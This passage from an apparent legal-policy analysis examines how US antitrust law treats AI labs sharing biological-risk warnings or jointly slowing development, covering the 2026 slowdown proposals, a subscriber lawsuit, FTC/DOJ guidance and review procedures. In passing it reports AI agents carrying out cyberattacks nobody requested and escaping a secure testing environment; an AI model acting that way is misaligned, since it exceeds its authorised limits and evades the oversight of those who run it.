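| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who can trigger pauses at all the labs | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still substantial | One lab's failed test stops another lab's product |
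| Legal requirement | Nothing to one another; each obeys the law | None from complying | Someone has to pass the law |

Felstead notes that a pause works better if labs commit to it, notify one another, check compliance and punish anyone who cheats, but that these same features help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. Using an auditor does not fully solve this problem, because courts have sometimes inferred an agreement among competitors who each signed a similar deal with the same middleman, knowing the others were doing the same.

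For biological risk, labs could probably drop the most troublesome part of the auditor version. Each lab could hire the auditor to test its models and decide in advance to withhold any that failed. The auditor could warn the other labs about the type of danger, but their models would stay on sale unless those models failed too. Many supporters of a pause want to slow the overall race, which this would not do. It would still deal with much of the biological danger, because a model that passes a good test gives an attacker much less help. The labs would need to adopt their policies separately, since a shared promise to withhold every failing model would bring back the problem of an agreed minimum.

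### The slowdown proposals and the lawsuit

The question became less hypothetical in 2026, although biology was not the main reason. Felstead describes an Anthropic Institute essay, published by June, in which the company expected to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead saw this as a sign that a coordinated pause needed legal attention, but did not favor a general exemption for AI labs.

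On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive made a more detailed proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, listed bioterrorism among the dangers of AI, but was chiefly worried about AI that speeds up its own development and about an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had requested. The plan had three steps:

1. Each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
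2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei did not propose halting all training, and he acknowledged that parts of the second step were legally difficult and would need government support. The government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), but it would not have to take part in the companies' discussions.

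Amodei wrote in the essay that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This explains why a company might agree to slow down, but in court a plaintiff's lawyer would read it as an admission that the companies would stop competing on speed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. Amodei's concern may well be sincere, but a joint slowdown would tend to protect whoever was ahead.

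OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis responded favorably in public the day the essay appeared. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief disclosed the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. President Trump, meanwhile, rejected the calls for regulation.

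#### Buist v. Anthropic

Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on September 18. Each pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They seek treble damages and an injunction.

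The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports. They have no internal documents or confidential witnesses (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They argue that the request for a waiver shows that the companies knew the legal risk, and that OpenAI's decision to proceed without one shows intent.

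The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Under *Professional Engineers*, they do not need to, because an agreement to suppress competition can be illegal even when the concerns behind it are sincere.

The plaintiffs' harder task is to prove that an agreement exists. Executives can support the same idea without promising one another anything, and nobody in the public exchange appears to have named a model, a limit or a date. Much of Amodei's plan also asks for government action, which companies may seek together, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to that. The request for a waiver seems like weak evidence of guilt, since a careful company might ask for one because it did not intend to go ahead without permission. OpenAI's private talks may be more important. If documents from those talks contained a promise to slow down, the plaintiffs' case would be much stronger.

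The subscribers must also show a loss. They sued six days after the essay appeared, so any slowdown had little time to affect the products they were paying for. Parekh reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supported the proposal, but the subscribers did not sue Microsoft.

No ruling on whether *Buist* can proceed appears to have been reported by early December 2026. If a judge dismisses the case for lack of an agreement, the decision may do little to clarify whether a real agreement to delay would be legal. A three-month pause signed by two labs would give a plaintiff the evidence of an agreement that the *Buist* plaintiffs seem to lack.

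#### Limits on capability

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic also took some voluntary steps on its own. Amodei still considered a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

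Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development. It matters legally whether the labs do this through Congress or by private agreement. They can jointly ask Congress for the limits Amodei described and then obey them. If they agreed privately to similar limits, they would be deciding together how good their products may be, which is close to an output restriction even if every lab could keep selling its existing models. A limit on general ability would be a crude response to biological risk, because a model can excel at mathematics or programming without being dangerous in biology. A limit tied to a biological test would remove less competition and so be somewhat easier to defend.

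### Deciding alone

The Supreme Court said in *Professional Engineers* that an individual engineer could refuse to discuss fees until the project was clear. A lab acting alone is likewise free to keep a dangerous model off the market for three months or forever. According to a Fortune headline, OpenAI paused training on its own for a second time in late September after its agents again escaped a secure testing environment.

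The lab may also announce its decision. It could tell customers that it will release the model once the model passes the lab's own biological safety test, and explain why. It should avoid promising to wait three months if its main rival does the same, because that sounds like an offer to the rival. Making the offer in public does not necessarily protect the lab. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, which had used a public call with stock analysts to suggest how it and its only major rival could end a price war.

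A commitment that a lab makes on its own can later become an agreement. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AI with broadly human-level abilities before OpenAI does. Felstead notes that a lab can stop competing without anyone's consent, but would presumably need an agreement with the rival to assist it.

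The two labs with dangerous models can still warn each other about the biological capability, as long as they leave out release plans and decide separately whether to wait. Both may well delay, since each has its own reasons to avoid helping with an attack. But if one lab waits and the other releases its model, the first loses customers and the public is still in danger. The cautious lab can publish its reasons or ask the government to step in, but agreeing with its rival to wait would risk breaking antitrust law.

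## What have the FTC and the Justice Department said, and what guidance could they issue?

Two labs that want to warn each other about a biological capability have very little official guidance. The FTC and the Justice Department have never issued guidance on AI safety. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they have been considering a replacement since February 2026. The closest document still in force is a 2014 statement about computer attacks.

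### The 2000 guidelines

In April 2000, the agencies published the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which explained how they would examine joint projects. The FTC had held five hearings in 1997 on whether unclear law was hindering useful joint ventures, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group. The agencies used the same two tests as the courts, and reserved the per se rule for agreements that "always or almost always" tend to raise prices or reduce output. They also accepted that competitors often need to share information for a legitimate project to work, as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz noted in its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ’s Request for Comment* (2026).

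The guidelines also contained a safety zone. The agencies said they would ordinarily not challenge a collaboration if it and its participants together had no more than 20% of each market it might affect. The zone did not cover agreements that were illegal per se, agreements that the agencies would challenge without a detailed study of the market, or collaborations that worked like mergers. For example, three startups with 4% of a market each could have shared a testing laboratory with little risk of a challenge, but the zone would not have protected them if they had also agreed on prices. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) wants the agencies to keep all three exceptions in any new version.

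Four labs could have used the zone only if their shares averaged 5% or less. No court has settled how to define the market for frontier models, and the labs' shares depend heavily on that definition. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would almost certainly exceed 20% together in any market made up of leading models. To use the zone, they would have had to argue that they also compete with a much wider range of software. Even that might have failed, because the limit applied to every affected market, and the labs might have a large share of a narrower one, such as AI tools for biologists.

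The agencies would have looked more closely at a project outside the zone, but it was not automatically illegal. A joint delay might have fallen outside the zone even if the labs were tiny, because a court could treat it as illegal per se.

The guidelines had a separate safety zone for research, which health-care companies in particular relied on, according to Williams Mullen's *New Antitrust Collaboration Guidelines Comment Deadline Approaches*. It depended on the number of competing research efforts instead of market shares. The agencies ordinarily would not challenge a joint research project for its effect on innovation if at least three independent efforts outside it had the means and incentive to do closely similar research. Four labs studying biological filters together might have met this test, since Meta, SpaceXAI and several Chinese developers would still have been working separately.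 But the labs would have needed to show that those companies had an incentive to work on biological safeguards, which is less obvious.

Neither zone did much to protect a simple warning about a flaw. An anonymous antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's series *The Prompt* (2026) called the 2000 guidelines "murkier" on information exchange than the old health-care statements, and said that many lawyers had relied more on those statements. The labs therefore lost less when the agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 than the complaints might suggest.

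### The withdrawal

The agencies withdrew the guidelines on December 11, 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. They said the guidelines did not reflect how the Supreme Court and appeals courts had developed the law since 2000, according to Hogan Lovells' *The FTC and DOJ seek public comment on antitrust guidance*. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, quotes the agencies as also saying that the guidelines risked creating safe harbors with "no basis in federal antitrust statutes", relied on outdated methods of analysis, and failed to address changes such as AI and algorithmic pricing.

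The agencies did not offer a replacement. They told businesses to review the statutes and case law instead, as American Action Forum's *Guidance on Business Collaborations* (2026) points out. That advice helps a lab little, because no court has decided a case about AI safety cooperation.

The complaint about the guidelines' age was fair, but it was a better reason to revise them than to remove them. ICLE answers the complaint about safe harbors well by explaining that the agencies used the safety zones to describe conduct they did not intend to pursue, without changing the law or granting immunity. Antitrust statutes neither require nor forbid such a statement. The agencies may still have worried that companies were treating the zones as law.

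Melissa Holyoak, then an FTC commissioner, dissented from the withdrawal, warning that it would leave businesses "grasping in the dark" and objecting that the agencies had not even hinted at plans for a replacement. Andrew Ferguson, another commissioner, argued that guidance should properly inform the public of the FTC's position on enforcement. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman the next month and has since said that the previous leadership acted "entirely out of spite and resentment". Nearly two years after the withdrawal, the agencies have not replaced the guidelines, although critics of the withdrawal have been in charge for almost all of that time.

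### The 2014 statement on cybersecurity

The FTC and the Justice Department dealt with a similar problem in April 2014. Some companies hesitated to tell competitors about computer attacks because their lawyers had warned that sharing information might raise antitrust concerns. The agencies responded with a joint policy statement saying they did not believe that antitrust law was, or should be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", as quoted in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

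The statement covered technical information about threats, such as the signatures that identify malicious software, the internet addresses that attackers use, their methods and the defenses against them. The agencies did not create an exemption. They applied the rule of reason and explained why this kind of sharing would usually pass:

1. It has a valuable purpose, because it helps companies protect their networks.
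2. The information is technical, and very different from prices, output or business plans.
3. A company that learns about an attack is therefore unlikely to use the information to coordinate with its competitors.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute notes that the agencies specifically said the 2024 withdrawal did not affect the 2014 statement.

This reasoning applies well to a broken biological filter. A method for getting dangerous answers past a filter is much like a method for getting past a firewall, and neither reveals what a competitor will charge. The Competitive Enterprise Institute still considers the statement inadequate for AI, because the agencies wrote it with threat signatures and internet addresses in mind, not jailbreaks or poisoned training data. The gap seems to be more in the statement's wording than in its reasoning. But a cautious lawyer relies on the wording, and might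 not want to argue in court that a virology question counts as a cyberattack.

The reasoning is weaker for some other warnings about biology. A warning that a model can now plan dangerous laboratory work describes the sender's own product, whereas information about malicious software describes something an outsider made. A lab can't rely much on the 2014 statement to share such a warning, because the agencies wanted to keep companies' plans for new products, among other things, out of the exchange.

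Sharing reports about suspicious customers raises another difficulty. A lab that bans a biologist loses a customer, and the biologist may lose an important tool, whereas a company rarely loses a sale by blocking an attacker's internet address. A report about an account can still be a legitimate warning, but the agencies could not describe it as purely technical.

Finally, a company can usually publish the details of a software flaw after repairing it, but some information about biological misuse stays dangerous indefinitely. Customers and smaller developers may therefore never be able to check what the large labs told one another. Any guidance for biological risk would have to allow more secrecy than the agencies normally like, and would need some other way to catch abuse.

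### The 2026 inquiry

On February 23, 2026, the agencies asked the public what new guidance on collaborations should contain (docket ATR-2026-0001). In its announcement, the Justice Department asked which topics, technologies and business models needed guidance. It gave joint licensing, algorithmic pricing, labor collaborations and the sharing of information and data as examples. The announcement did not mention AI safety. Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Antitrust Division, said that collaborations that help competition were "not only permissible but also encouraged".

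The agencies first set an April 24 deadline for comments and then extended it to May 21, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). Each comment could be up to 18 pages long.

The agencies do not appear to have published a draft or final version of the guidelines by early December 2026. They were still revising them in July, according to the Chamber of Commerce, and experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety in mid-November. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reported that Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, quietly took over direct oversight of the Antitrust Division in late June. It is unclear whether this has delayed the guidelines.

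The agencies can issue guidance on AI before they finish the general guidelines. The law firm Pillsbury points out that they have issued shorter statements on particular problems before, including one on cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic. The White House has also shown some interest in helping labs cooperate. In an April memo, it promised to help the private sector coordinate against foreign companies that copy American models by training on the models' answers.

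### What the comments asked for

Several groups used the inquiry to ask for guidance on AI security risks. Just Security lists among them RAND, a research organization, and the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank that works on biological threats. Their support matters because they are concerned mainly with security, whereas most of the other commenters usually write about markets and regulation. Just Security's article is not neutral, because members of the Law Reform Institute wrote it, and the institute also sent a comment and advised the sponsors of S. 5105, the exemption now before the Senate.

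The Competitive Enterprise Institute made one of the broadest requests, asking for a safe harbor that covers cooperation on both AI security (protection against attackers) and AI safety (whether a model behaves as intended). It gives "hallucinations", a model's confident false statements, as an example of a safety issue. This is too broad for a safe harbor meant to deal with serious dangers. Customers choose between models partly by how often the models hallucinate, so labs that cooperated on hallucinations would be cooperating on ordinary product quality.

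ICLE asked the agencies to restore the 20% zone and to add a 25% zone for research, with two years of continued protection for a collaboration that outgrows either limit. These would help smaller developers but probably not the leading labs. Two of its other proposals would apply whatever the companies' market shares:

- Companies could share technical information about cyber threats as long as they left out commercial information.
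- Companies could share data more generally if an independent party ran the exchange, the data was aggregated or anonymous, it revealed no current prices, output or business plans, and other companies could join on equal terms.

A biological warning does not fit neatly into either category. It is not quite a cyber threat, and aggregating it would usually make it useless, although an intermediary could sometimes make it anonymous. The agencies could solve the problem by adding biological misuse to the category for cyber threats.

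Abbott came closest to doing this, and asked the agencies to allow joint measures that stop models from producing dangerous content or helping "bad actors", including sharing signs of abuse. Abbott's reason is that a lab that sells a dangerous model does not bear all the harm it may do to others. This is a good argument to make to the agencies, which can choose which cases to bring, but it would be less useful in court because of *Professional Engineers*.

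Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups, and its comment reflects their interests. The firm wants a safe harbor for sharing information about the misuse of AI models, and argues that unclear rules hurt small companies most because large ones can afford to have lawyers review every project. But it would exclude companies with market power in highly concentrated industries from the safe harbor, and would still treat exchanges about innovation plans as "highly suspect".

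To identify such industries, the firm suggests borrowing a measure from the agencies' merger guidelines. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of each company's percentage share of a market, and the agencies call a market highly concentrated if the total is above 1,800. Four companies with 25% each would score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Six companies with equal shares would score about 1,667, just below the threshold, but the score rises as the shares become less equal. The leading labs could therefore easily lose the protection that Andreessen Horowitz proposes. That would make sense for most kinds of cooperation, but it would be a mistake for biological warnings, because the labs with the most capable models are likely to discover new dangers first.

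The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which generally favors stronger enforcement, opposes safe harbors altogether. The summary of its comment does not mention AI safety, but several of its recommendations would affect the labs. It wants the agencies to count only benefits in the market where the harm occurs, and to require companies to prove that their justifications are not pretexts. It also wants them to drop the suggestion that enforcement may deter useful collaborations. ICLE and Abbott treat that deterrence as the main problem, so the disagreement is partly about how much enforcement deters such collaborations, which nobody has measured well.

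| Commenter | Safe harbor for safety information | Could the leading labs use it for biological warnings? |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive Enterprise Institute | Yes, for AI safety and security in general | Probably |
| ICLE | Yes, for technical cyber threats, and for other data under four conditions | Only if the agencies added biological misuse |
| Abbott | Yes, including for measures against dangerous content | Probably, unless safety was a pretext |
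| Andreessen Horowitz | Yes, for misuse of models, but not for companies with market power in highly concentrated industries | Probably not |
| American Antitrust Institute | No safe harbors of any kind | No, but the exchange could still be lawful |

All five could probably accept a narrow exchange of technical warnings that any capable developer could join. The American Antitrust Institute would let the courts decide whether it is legal, while the other four would want the agencies to approve it in advance.

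### What officials said in autumn 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive asked for a waiver that would let companies discuss slowing AI development. FTC chairman Ferguson responded on September 15 at an event at Georgetown University. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the regulations would protect them from new competitors. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) described his remarks as the first public sign of the Trump administration's view. Ferguson did not name Anthropic, called the remarks a personal opinion, and noted that the president would set federal AI policy.

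At about the same time, a senior US official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

By early October the administration's language had become harsher. AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, and the administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Outside the government, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they also proposed a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

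None of these remarks was about labs warning each other of biological risks. Ferguson's objection to an exemption for slowing down is consistent with his argument since 2024 that businesses need clear guidance from the agencies. But officials may see any request about safety as part of the campaign for a slowdown, so a lab that mainly wants to share warnings would do better to ask for that separately.

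#### The Chamber of Commerce panel

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel of antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities need special protection. Most of the experts whose answers it published opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. One thought a standards body could handle safety within existing law. Another preferred regulation, saying the major developers had already shown they could not be trusted to prevent harm by themselves. A third pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

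The Chamber is a business group and did not claim that its panel was representative. But the panel's experts include former senior officials of both agencies from seven administrations, so their reluctance to support an exemption is notable.

The panel disagreed more about the agencies than about the law. One expert stressed that they should answer companies' requests promptly. Another thought that a business review letter, in which the DOJ says whether it intends to challenge a particular plan, would suit the problem well, but had little confidence in the current agencies. A third preferred guidance to legislation because the agencies can easily change or withdraw guidance that no longer works. That flexibility is useful in such a fast-changing field, but it worries companies because the agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines without a transition period.

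### What a statement on biological risk could contain

The agencies could issue a short statement on biological risk, modeled on their 2014 statement. They would not need to decide whether labs may slow down together, and they should say explicitly that the statement does not cover that question. Leaving it out would make the statement much easier for officials like Ferguson to support.

The statement should first define the information it covers. A workable definition would be technical information that another developer reasonably needs to find, test or repair a weakness in its safeguards against biological misuse, or to recognize such misuse on its own systems. This would include ways to reproduce a filter failure, test methods, repairs, and patterns of behavior that suggest someone is hiding a dangerous project. The statement should apply regardless of market share. It should also name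 biology explicitly, so that lawyers do not have to argue that it is a branch of cybersecurity.

The agencies should then list what labs must leave out: prices, costs, computing capacity, release dates, customers' contract terms and general research plans. The agencies should also exclude any agreement about what the recipients will do.

#### Handling rules

Rules for handling shared information would help prevent abuse. Abbott suggests independent administrators, access controls and "clean rooms", which let people work with sensitive data without taking it away. For ordinary exchanges, the agencies could expect labs to use an intermediary and to keep commercial staff from seeing the reports. Those steps could delay a report of an urgent flaw for days, so in that case the agencies should let an engineer send the technical details directly to the people who can repair it, as long as the lab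 keeps a copy and has a lawyer review it soon afterward.

The exchange should also be open to any developer that has a relevant model and can keep hazardous details secure. This would address much of the concern that large labs might use safety to shut out small ones. But security requirements can also exclude small developers, because a startup may have only two engineers and no lawyer to review reports. The agencies could reduce the burden with a standard form and simpler rules for small companies.

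Nobody outside the exchange could read the most hazardous reports, so the agencies might require labs to keep them for several years and show them on request. Some labs would dislike this, but it would let the agencies look for hidden commercial discussions without publishing dangerous information.

#### Unreleased models

Unreleased models are the hardest part of the guidance to write. If the agencies excluded all information about them, many warnings would come too late, but if they covered all of it, a lab could show rivals its next product under the label of a safety report. Andreessen Horowitz's suspicion of exchanges about innovation plans is therefore reasonable here.

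A middle option is guidance that covers only warnings that name the dangerous ability and explain how to test for it. Sometimes the training method will be the main danger, because any lab that uses it may produce the same ability. In that case, the lab that discovered the danger could give the details to a government testing body, which could decide what other developers need to know. This would be slower and would require labs to trust the government with commercial secrets.

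#### Examples and quick answers

Worked examples would probably help engineers more than definitions, and Andreessen Horowitz asks for clear examples. In one example, the agencies could approve a warning about a broken filter, then explain why adding a release date would change their answer. Another could cover a warning based on an unreleased model.

The examples will not cover everything, so labs also need a way to ask the agencies about other cases. Getting an opinion from either agency under existing procedures often takes months, according to Just Security. In their COVID-19 statement, the agencies said they would aim to answer requests about public health within seven days of receiving the information they needed. They could set a similar target for biological risk. Even seven days may be too long for a serious flaw, so labs should use this procedure for unusual arrangements, not for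 routine warnings.

Lastly, the agencies should promise not to challenge past exchanges that followed the statement, even if they later withdraw it. Otherwise, a lab might rely on the statement for years and then face an investigation by new officials who disagree with it. The agencies should also give notice before withdrawing the statement.

### What guidance cannot do

Even a very good statement would not bind courts or private plaintiffs. A judge may find the agencies' reasoning persuasive but does not have to follow it. State attorneys general can also reach their own conclusions, especially under their own states' laws. Just Security stresses these limits to argue that Congress should act, but it is right about the law. Even after the 2014 statement, Congress thought it necessary to pass a statute in 2015 to protect the sharing of cyber-threat information.

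A friendly statement from the FTC or the Justice Department would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit that Scripps News reported in September.

Guidance could even help a plaintiff. If the agencies said that labs should never include release dates in a warning, and a lab included one, the plaintiff would quote the guidance to the judge. A careful lab should still prefer to have guidance, because its engineers would know what to leave out of a warning.

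These limits matter less for a warning about a broken filter, because the risk of a successful private lawsuit is small anyway. Lawyers' caution is the main obstacle to such a warning, and a clear statement from the agencies might remove it. Even with such a statement, private plaintiffs could still sue for damages over a joint delay, and the agencies have no power to waive those damages.

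## How can labs get protection before they act?

Until the agencies issue guidance on AI safety, labs that want legal protection have to apply for it themselves or rely on a statute. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection. He is right, but most of the formal routes take weeks or months, so they are more useful for approving a system for sending warnings than any single warning.

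### Business review letters

Between 1991 and 2021, the Justice Department issued more than 150 business review letters, in which it told companies whether it intended to challenge their plans. It then stopped for about five years. On July 8, 2026, Dina Kallay, one of its senior antitrust officials, restarted the program with an "open invitation" to companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026).

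Applicants have to describe their plan completely. The Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure* requires copies of every operative document and a written account of any oral understandings. For an exchange of information, the department's *What Is A Business Review?* asks for more, including the applicants' ten largest customers in the market, the importance of competitors outside the exchange, documents that discuss whether the exchange is legal, and a sample of all the information the companies plan to share.

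Submitting a real biological warning as the sample is risky, because it might show how to defeat a filter. The department publishes the request and its answer as soon as it decides, and normally releases the supporting material within 30 days. Applicants can ask for a delay in releasing particular documents, but the department has the final say. The labs could avoid most of the risk by submitting a sample notice with harmless examples, like the one the testers wrote in the opening case.

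The department aims to answer a complete request about an information exchange within 60 to 90 days, but does not promise to. Lent and Keskey (2020), in *Competitor Collaborations During COVID-19*, put the usual wait before the pandemic at 127 days. Morrison Foerster gives a range of three to six months and warns that staff shortages could now lengthen the wait.

The protection is also fairly narrow:

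- The letter states only what the department intends on the day it signs. It can change its mind, although it has never brought a criminal case over conduct that the applicants had fully disclosed.
- Like general guidance, the letter does not bind courts, private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.
- The letter covers only those who joined the request, so a startup that joined the exchange later might have to apply for its own.

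Applying also carries some risk. The department may decline to answer, and if the labs withdraw their request, it can keep their documents and use them in an investigation. If two labs asked about a joint delay and received a discouraging answer, private plaintiffs would also have a public description of the labs' plan.

A business review is better suited to clearing a system for sending warnings than to clearing a single urgent warning. The labs could submit their rule for choosing recipients, their list of facts to leave out and a sample notice. If the Justice Department approved, engineers could send later warnings without asking again, as long as they followed the procedure. Felstead considers this more onerous for labs than general guidance, but suggests that the department could encourage them to apply.

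#### The cyber-threat letters

The department has approved similar systems for computer security. In 2000 the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit, asked the department about a program in which energy companies would share information about cyberattacks. The companies planned to exchange good security practices, flaws in particular products and the results of security tests, and might later add real-time reports of attacks.

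The Justice Department replied on October 2, 2000, that it did not intend to challenge the program. Any company directly involved in producing or delivering energy could join on equal terms. Members would not discuss prices, capacity or future plans. The institute would not recommend for or against any product, and each company would decide alone what to buy. The department thought the program might help competition if it lowered the cost of security and customers shared the savings.

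This is a close precedent for sharing warnings about filters, and especially for approving a whole system before anyone has a warning to send. However, many of the flaws that the energy companies discussed were in equipment they had bought from others, while the labs would be discussing flaws in their own competing products. The ban on discussing future products would also make it hard to warn about an unreleased model.

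CyberPoint asked the Department of Justice to review TruSTAR, its platform for companies to report cyberattacks and work on solutions, and the department approved it in October 2014. Members could submit reports and talk to one another anonymously, but before joining they had to agree not to share competitively sensitive information (Department of Justice, 2014). An intermediary for biological warnings could copy both features, although recipients may trust an anonymous warning less unless the intermediary has tested it.

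The department did not give the date of the request in its 2000 letter or its 2014 announcement, so neither shows how long the applicants waited.

#### The COVID-19 letters

The department answered much faster during the pandemic, when the agencies promised to respond to public-health requests within seven days. Lent and Keskey report that the department issued seven letters in the eight months to August 2020, four of them on this fast track. It had averaged about two a year from 2004 to 2019.

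Five medical distributors sent the first request on March 30, 2020. They wanted to help the government find and deliver protective equipment and medicines, and the Justice Department approved the request five days later. It approved another supplier's request for similar work on April 20, after six days, according to the law firm White & Case's *For COVID-19 Competitor Collaborations*.

The letter most relevant to AI labs concerned monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that can help the immune system fight a virus. Six drug companies, including Eli Lilly, AstraZeneca and GSK, wanted to tell one another how much manufacturing capacity each had reserved for possible COVID-19 treatments, before regulators had approved any of the drugs. They applied on July 15, and the Justice Department approved their plan on July 23.

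Competitors normally should not discuss capacity, because they could use the information to limit supply. The department accepted this exchange because the companies wanted to produce more. Few factories could make these drugs at scale, preparing one could take several months, and no company could meet the expected demand by itself. Each company would decide alone how much capacity to offer, and none would share its costs, prices or research plans. The companies also promised to stop the exchange once the crisis ended.

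This reasoning helps a lab that wants to send a warning about a filter, because such a warning is less commercially sensitive than information about manufacturing capacity. It offers little help to two labs that want to delay their models, because the drug companies were trying to bring products to market sooner. The department said it would be concerned if the companies jointly cut the supply of other antibody treatments.

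The pandemic letters lasted one year, and the fast track covered only COVID-19 projects. The department also reviewed some work that was already under way, which it normally refuses to do. A similar exception for biological risk would let a lab send an urgent warning first and apply for approval afterward. Without it, even a five-day review would leave a broken filter unrepaired for too long.

### FTC advisory opinions

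The FTC can also tell a company in advance what it thinks of a specific plan. The commissioners may issue a formal opinion if the plan raises a new or substantial legal question or attracts significant public interest. Warnings about biological risks between AI labs would probably meet both tests. More often, FTC staff write the opinion. Either way, the labs would have to describe the plan in full, and the FTC would publish its answer.

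An opinion from the FTC's commissioners protects a company better than one from the agency's staff. If the commissioners later withdraw their opinion, the FTC will not act against the company for what it did in good-faith reliance on it, provided that the company disclosed all the relevant facts and stops promptly when told to. A staff opinion carries no such promise, so the commissioners can withdraw it and bring a case.

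Neither an FTC opinion nor a Justice Department business review letter binds the other agency. The labs might want both, since only the FTC can enforce section 5 of the FTC Act. A positive answer from either agency would still make a challenge by the other much less likely.

In 2020 the agencies said these reviews generally took "several months", according to the American Health Law Association. The Department of Justice announced that the seven-day promise also applied to FTC staff opinions, so the FTC could presumably offer a fast track for biological risk.

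### The research statute

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research without requiring agency approval. Congress passed the original version in 1984 out of concern that fear of antitrust lawsuits was slowing American research, and extended it to joint production in 1993.

Under the act, courts must apply the rule of reason, not the per se rule, when they judge companies for making or carrying out a contract for a qualifying joint venture. If the companies have also notified the agencies, a plaintiff who wins can collect only actual damages, plus interest and legal costs, not treble damages. Both protections also apply under similar state laws, and a company that defeats a frivolous lawsuit may be able to recover its legal fees.

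To file a notification, the companies only have to tell both agencies who is taking part and what the venture is for, within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The government then publishes a short notice in the Federal Register, its official journal, and keeps the rest of the filing confidential. Notification suits biological work much better than a business review because the labs can describe their project in general terms without submitting a sample warning.

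The act defines a joint venture broadly. The definition Felstead quotes includes experiments, the testing of models and prototypes, and the "collection, exchange, and analysis of research or production information". Labs that designed a common test of biological uplift would very likely qualify. An exchange of technical warnings might also qualify, although a judge could decide that a service for reporting filter failures is not joint research.

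#### What the act leaves out

The act excludes several kinds of conduct. Companies may not use it to protect:

- exchanges about costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution that the venture does not reasonably need
- agreements that restrict how a participant markets, distributes or provides a product
- agreements to divide a market.

Conduct on this list is not automatically illegal, but the act does not protect it. The act would not cover a joint delay, because a delay restricts when each lab may provide its product, or an agreement to refuse certain customers. In the invented case, the act might cover the description of the flaw, but not the question about holding back the next model.

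Felstead suggests amending the act to cover pauses that respond to specific dangers, if the companies agree on them through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. The amendment would reduce the legal risk of pausing but would not grant immunity. A court would still have to apply the rule of reason, and after *Professional Engineers* it might give the safety benefits little weight.

#### Does it work for urgent warnings?

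Just Security argues that labs will generally be unable to use the act, because formal contracts do not suit fast-moving research. This is a fair objection if labs have to negotiate a contract for every warning, but they could sign one in advance, notify the agencies, and then exchange warnings under it for years. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have a written agreement that works this way.

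It is unclear whether the Forum has filed a notification for that agreement. If it did not file within 90 days after the members signed in early 2025, it has probably missed the deadline, though a new agreement with more developers might give it another chance to file. At least one AI organization has used the act. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes tests of AI performance and safety, filed its first notification in 2020.

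Filing is cheap, so labs planning a joint biological project have little reason not to do it. The main drawback is that the notice makes the project and its members public, including to lawyers looking for companies to sue.

### The 2004 law on standards bodies

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gave similar protection to organizations that write technical standards. Courts must judge their standards work under the rule of reason, and an organization that notifies the agencies pays only actual damages if it loses an antitrust suit.

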